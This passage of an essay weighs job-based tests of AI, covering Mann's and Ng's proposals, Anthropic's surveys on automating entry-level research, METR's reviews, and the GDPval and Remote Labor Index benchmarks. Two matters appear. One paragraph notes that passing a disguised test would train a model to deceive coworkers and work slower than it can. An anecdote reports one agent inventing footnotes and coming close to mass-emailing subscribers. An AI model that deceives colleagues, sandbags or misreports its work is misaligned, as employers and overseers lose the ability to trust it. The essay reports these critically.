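Ng doesn't say how many judges or kinds of work a pass requires. An AI that did well in the call centre would show that it can learn call-centre work quickly, which is impressive but far short of Ng's own definition of AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The choice of judge could also decide the result. Ng writes that it would be "a good thing" if every AI system failed, because this would lower inflated expectations and reduce the risk of an investment bubble. He may be right, but someone without a preferred result should set the tasks.

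### The argument against disguise

Ng deliberately leaves out the requirement that the AI pass as human. In his view, the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran Turing's test, showed that a program needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges, perhaps more than it needed intelligence. He thinks a test should measure useful work, because that is what developers today mainly want from AI.

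The software engineer Steve Newman had already made a similar argument in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2023). He pointed out that ELIZA, a 1960s program with a stock of canned replies, misled some people who chatted with it. He thought a longer version of Turing's test might catch shallow programs, but the result would still depend on the examiner's quirks, and the computer would still have to act human as well as intelligent.

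Newman instead wanted to ask whether an AI could hold down a job. He suggested giving it trial projects that would take a skilled person hours, days or longer, and comparing it with the people who normally do that work. He couldn't see how to design such a project for jobs that involve a lot of contact with colleagues or customers. Ng's call centre example, which includes live calls, is one way to do it.

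Their objection matters more over a month than over a five-minute chat, because colleagues will eventually ask a new bookkeeper personal questions, such as where it grew up. To stay hidden, an AI would need a false life story, plausible lunch breaks and a habit of working more slowly than it can. None of this would make it better at bookkeeping, and it means training a model to deceive the people it works with.

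Mann's test still has the advantage of keeping the employer's bias for or against machines out of the decision, because it conceals whether the worker is an AI. Ng doesn't say whether his judge knows which subject is the AI, and a judge who knows could favor it or mark it down.

The test's organiser could conceal which contractors are AIs, just as a drug manufacturer makes the real pill and the dummy look alike for a trial. The organiser could have human and AI contractors work through the same text channel, rule out personal questions, and hold back finished work until a person could plausibly have done it. This would protect the employer's judgement without rewarding an AI for lying well. However, it would also hide the AI's speed, which is part of its value, and exclude jobs that depend on calls and meetings.

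The economist Erik Brynjolfsson objects to imitation itself as a goal for AI. In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, he argues that AI that copies what people do tends to replace them and weaken their bargaining power, while AI that helps people do new things leaves them able to claim a share of the gains. He also thinks imitation brings smaller benefits. If machines had taken over every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but none of the goods invented since.

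Brynjolfsson's warning is a stronger argument against adopting Mann's or Ng's test as a goal than against using it as a measurement. A tool that let every nurse care for twice as many patients would score nothing on either test, though it might do more good than an artificial bookkeeper. Mann only wants to know when a large change has arrived, and machines replacing workers would be one. But Ng hopes AI teams will aim at his test, which is what Brynjolfsson warns against. The warning applies less to Suleyman's test, because an AI could pass it by running a business in a way no person would.

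## How close AI has come to holding a job

Nobody appears to have run Mann's test as he described it, with employers hiring workers for a month or more without knowing whether they are human or AI. Mann said in 2025 that Anthropic had not tested the idea rigorously. Its models did extremely well in the company's own job interviews, but he said interviews predict job performance poorly. An interviewer asks clear questions for a few hours, so a model can do well without having to work out what needs doing.

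The evidence is therefore indirect. Anthropic has asked its staff whether Claude could replace a junior colleague, which is probably the closest anyone has come to applying Mann's question to a real job. Other researchers have given AI systems samples of paid work and compared the results with professionals' work.

### A junior researcher at Anthropic

Anthropic took up the question for safety reasons, because an AI that can do AI research might drive progress faster than people can check the results. In March 2025 the company set a threshold at fully automating entry-level AI research work, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The threshold covered only the work of a remote researcher, so Claude could meet it without a body.

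By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was scoring near the maximum on most of Anthropic's automated tests of this ability, so Anthropic could no longer use them to settle the question. It relied mainly on a survey instead, which asked 16 staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The evaluation organisation METR examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

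Five of the 16 participants did not at first choose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic followed up with them and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. After that, 15 participants put the chance under 50%, and one never answered directly. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR considered this inaccurate because of the one who never answered directly.

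METR's most important criticism was that someone who saw a 45% chance that Claude could replace a junior researcher had to choose the same lowest answer as someone who thought it impossible. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%. It also thought the sample was small and the framing leading. Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether stricter safeguards applied, and the table with the key question described abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk, though METR saw no sign that it had pressed them hard. METR's earlier experiments with software developers had also made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

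METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating an important field of research. These are stronger evidence against the automation of a whole field, which was METR's main concern, than against the possibility that the model could have filled one junior post.

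Anthropic repeated the exercise with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's safety documents, only one of 18 staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even though it had beaten the best human performance on every one of Anthropic's automated research tasks. The staff said it fell short in managing itself on ambiguous tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, judging which ideas were worth pursuing and checking its own work. The survey was small and the staff knew they were judging an AI, but they were familiar with both the model and the job.

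### More of the research, but whose job?

Anthropic has since replaced the entry-level threshold with a much higher one. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Claude would meet the threshold if it could substitute for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic takes "competitive" to mean within a factor of five, whereas Mann did not address price. The threshold would also be met if AI progress reached double its earlier pace and the automation of research was plausibly the main cause.

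Claude could meet the second condition without taking over anyone's job. METR had argued in its review of the February report that progress could still speed up enormously if people chose the direction while AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

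Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks compiled from its work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The ratings are hardly independent, because Anthropic used its own model to assess Claude's contribution. But if Anthropic rated both months in the same way, any steady bias would distort the increase less than the level.

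Claude could pass Mann's test even if it needs supervision, because junior researchers also get instructions and have managers who check their work. But the 26% could mean either that Claude leads a quarter of every researcher's work or that it leads nearly all the work of a quarter of them. It might pass the test for any of their jobs only in the second case.

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other companies'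 models. METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative, so outsiders can't check the most important evidence.

Anthropic has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already met it. She now works at METR but did not work on its review of Anthropic's August Risk Report, the company's regular account of the dangers its models pose. METR was more guarded in that review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the early warning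 threshold.

So AI may already be changing one line of work a great deal while people still hold all the jobs in it. Mann's test would register such a change only once an AI could work without a human colleague to decide what to try next.

### Set tasks and freelance projects

Research at an AI company is an unusual job, and one that AI developers have every reason to automate first. Two benchmarks published in 2025 cover other paid work. OpenAI's GDPval consists of set tasks from many occupations, while the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of complete freelance projects. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, compared them and found top scores that were very far apart:

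| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 projects from the freelance site Upwork |
| Where it came from | Experts devised it | Clients had paid for it |
| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | Designs, animations, audio and video |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| AI work at least as good as the professional's, best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

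OpenAI built GDPval around the nine industries that contribute most to US output, picking occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote from a price list. In another, a government service representative answers an inquiry about a savings plan. Experts compare an AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, then pick the better one or call it a tie.

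When GDPval was released, Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to human performance in nearly every sector, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

The Remote Labor Index is closer to a real purchase. Its freelancers had each worked at least 2,000 hours on Upwork, and clients had paid an average of about $600 for their projects. One project, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of their features, took 60 hours. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

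The first AI scores were very low, perhaps partly because the organisers allowed only an hour per project and installed little of the relevant software. They later allowed much more time and added programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 still scored only 4% each. AI companies have released much stronger models since February, so these figures are a better guide to the gap between the two benchmarks than to what AI can do now.

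Project length explains only part of that gap. A typical freelance project takes about as long as four GDPval tasks. If an AI had a 74% chance of matching a professional on each quarter of a project, and had to succeed on all four, it would still succeed about 30% of the time.

The kind of work probably matters more. Models have generally been weaker with images, sound and video than with text, and in these tests they often lacked the right tools. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 did not run on the test's Linux desktop, so the AI had to use less capable substitutes. In another set-up it had to generate video with a separate model that couldn't render text accurately. A freelancer with the same tools might also have disappointed the client. The 4% is therefore weak evidence about whether AI could do the work of accountants or paralegals, which the Remote Labor Index hardly covers.

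AI also seems to do worse when files are untidy. Brand and Burnham's third benchmark, APEX-Agents, has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law that take an expert only about two hours. But the AI has to find what it needs among duplicate files, half-finished projects and papers about other clients. The best score in February was 30%, far below GDPval's, even though the tasks were shorter. The score was lower partly because the developers deliberately refined the tasks to be hard for AI, and partly because answers were graded against a fixed list of correct facts. Still, the files in an office are much more like those in APEX-Agents than like a folder containing exactly the right price list.

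All three benchmarks leave out most of what happens between people at work. The AI gets one set of instructions and submits one set of results, with no chance to ask what the client meant or to respond when the client's needs change. It does not need to know the company's policies or strategy. Brand and Burnham conclude that even an AI with top scores would be a very useful assistant rather than a drop-in replacement. Professionals would delegate more and spend more of their time planning and checking, much as programmers already do.

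### Three tasks from one person's job

In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), an Epoch AI researcher describes trying to find out what benchmarks miss by giving AI three tasks from his own work. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task in early 2026 and judged the results by whether he would use them.

He first asked Claude Code to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. It quickly made a working site, but many of the site's predictions differed greatly from the real model's, and some features were missing. He then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from data he supplied, and gave it about forty comments over two rounds of feedback. Claude fixed some problems but created others, and he decided he would rather start from scratch.

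The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack and to Epoch AI's website. This tedious job usually takes him about two hours. Claude struggled to copy the text and ended up reading it from one screenshot after another. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas got the main text across but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the post to more than 10,000 subscribers.

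One person judged all three tasks, and he knew that the work came from an AI. The models are also out of date. At the time, he gave AI a 10% chance of managing the website by the end of 2026, 10% for the publishing task and 5% for the article. He put even odds on all three by about early 2029.

Even then, he didn't expect to lose his job. Once AI could do his current tasks, he expected to move to whatever it still couldn't do. His example is podcast interviews, for which his team prepares questions in advance. Even if Claude could write better questions, someone would still have to follow the conversation and think of good follow-ups on the spot. He argues that forecasts go wrong when people reduce a job to one activity and ask when AI will be able to do it, because they often discover the next bottleneck only when they reach it.

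That is a good argument about whether AI will take his present job, but it applies less well to Mann's test. An employer in Mann's trial hires for the job as it currently exists, so the AI would not fail just because people had found new things to do. It would still have to do all of that job, including the dull parts. The researcher found publishing easier than building the website, but the AI was worse at publishing. An employer who sees a new hire write a good article will naturally assume that it can also copy one into Substack.

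A month on the job would also show whether the AI learns from feedback such as the forty comments. A new writer who learned from an editor's first round of comments would need fewer on the next article, and fewer again by the fourth week. The researcher thought that Claude lacked context about his preferences, and expected AI to get better at learning continually. A benchmark that ends after one submission can't measure whether a worker improves with feedback, and even Ng's test allows only a few days of it. Such improvement may decide whether an employer finds the AI worth keeping, since repeating the same correction every week takes up a manager's time.

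### From a day's work to a month's

Mann's shortest contract is about 160 hours of full-time work, or 23 GDPval tasks. Based on the best scores from February 2026, experts would have preferred the AI's work on about 14 of those tasks, preferred a professional's on six, and called three a tie, a record good enough for many managers to keep a contractor.

But GDPval's main score doesn't measure how bad the six failures were. One might be a memo slightly duller than the professional's, and another an email that sent made-up footnotes to 10,000 subscribers. An employer can tolerate several dull memos but perhaps not one such email. Someone also has to prepare 23 complete sets of instructions and files. If the manager does this, the AI has taken over only part of the job, as in the North Korean scheme.

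Benchmarks may also understate an AI's chances. They compare the AI with finished professional work, not with the applicant an employer would otherwise hire, who would also make mistakes. A manager can answer questions and send work back, while these benchmarks allow only one submission. Brand and Burnham also suspect that better software around the models would raise some scores. An employer may accept slightly worse work if it arrives in minutes and costs very little.

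An AI would therefore have the best chance of passing Mann's trial in a job made up of short, complete written requests, such as answering inquiries about a savings plan. Its chances would be worse in a job where much of the work is finding out what someone wants. The Anthropic staff who doubted Mythos Preview were describing a junior job of this second kind. The AI-run shops and websites required the same independence for days or months, and most of them lost money.
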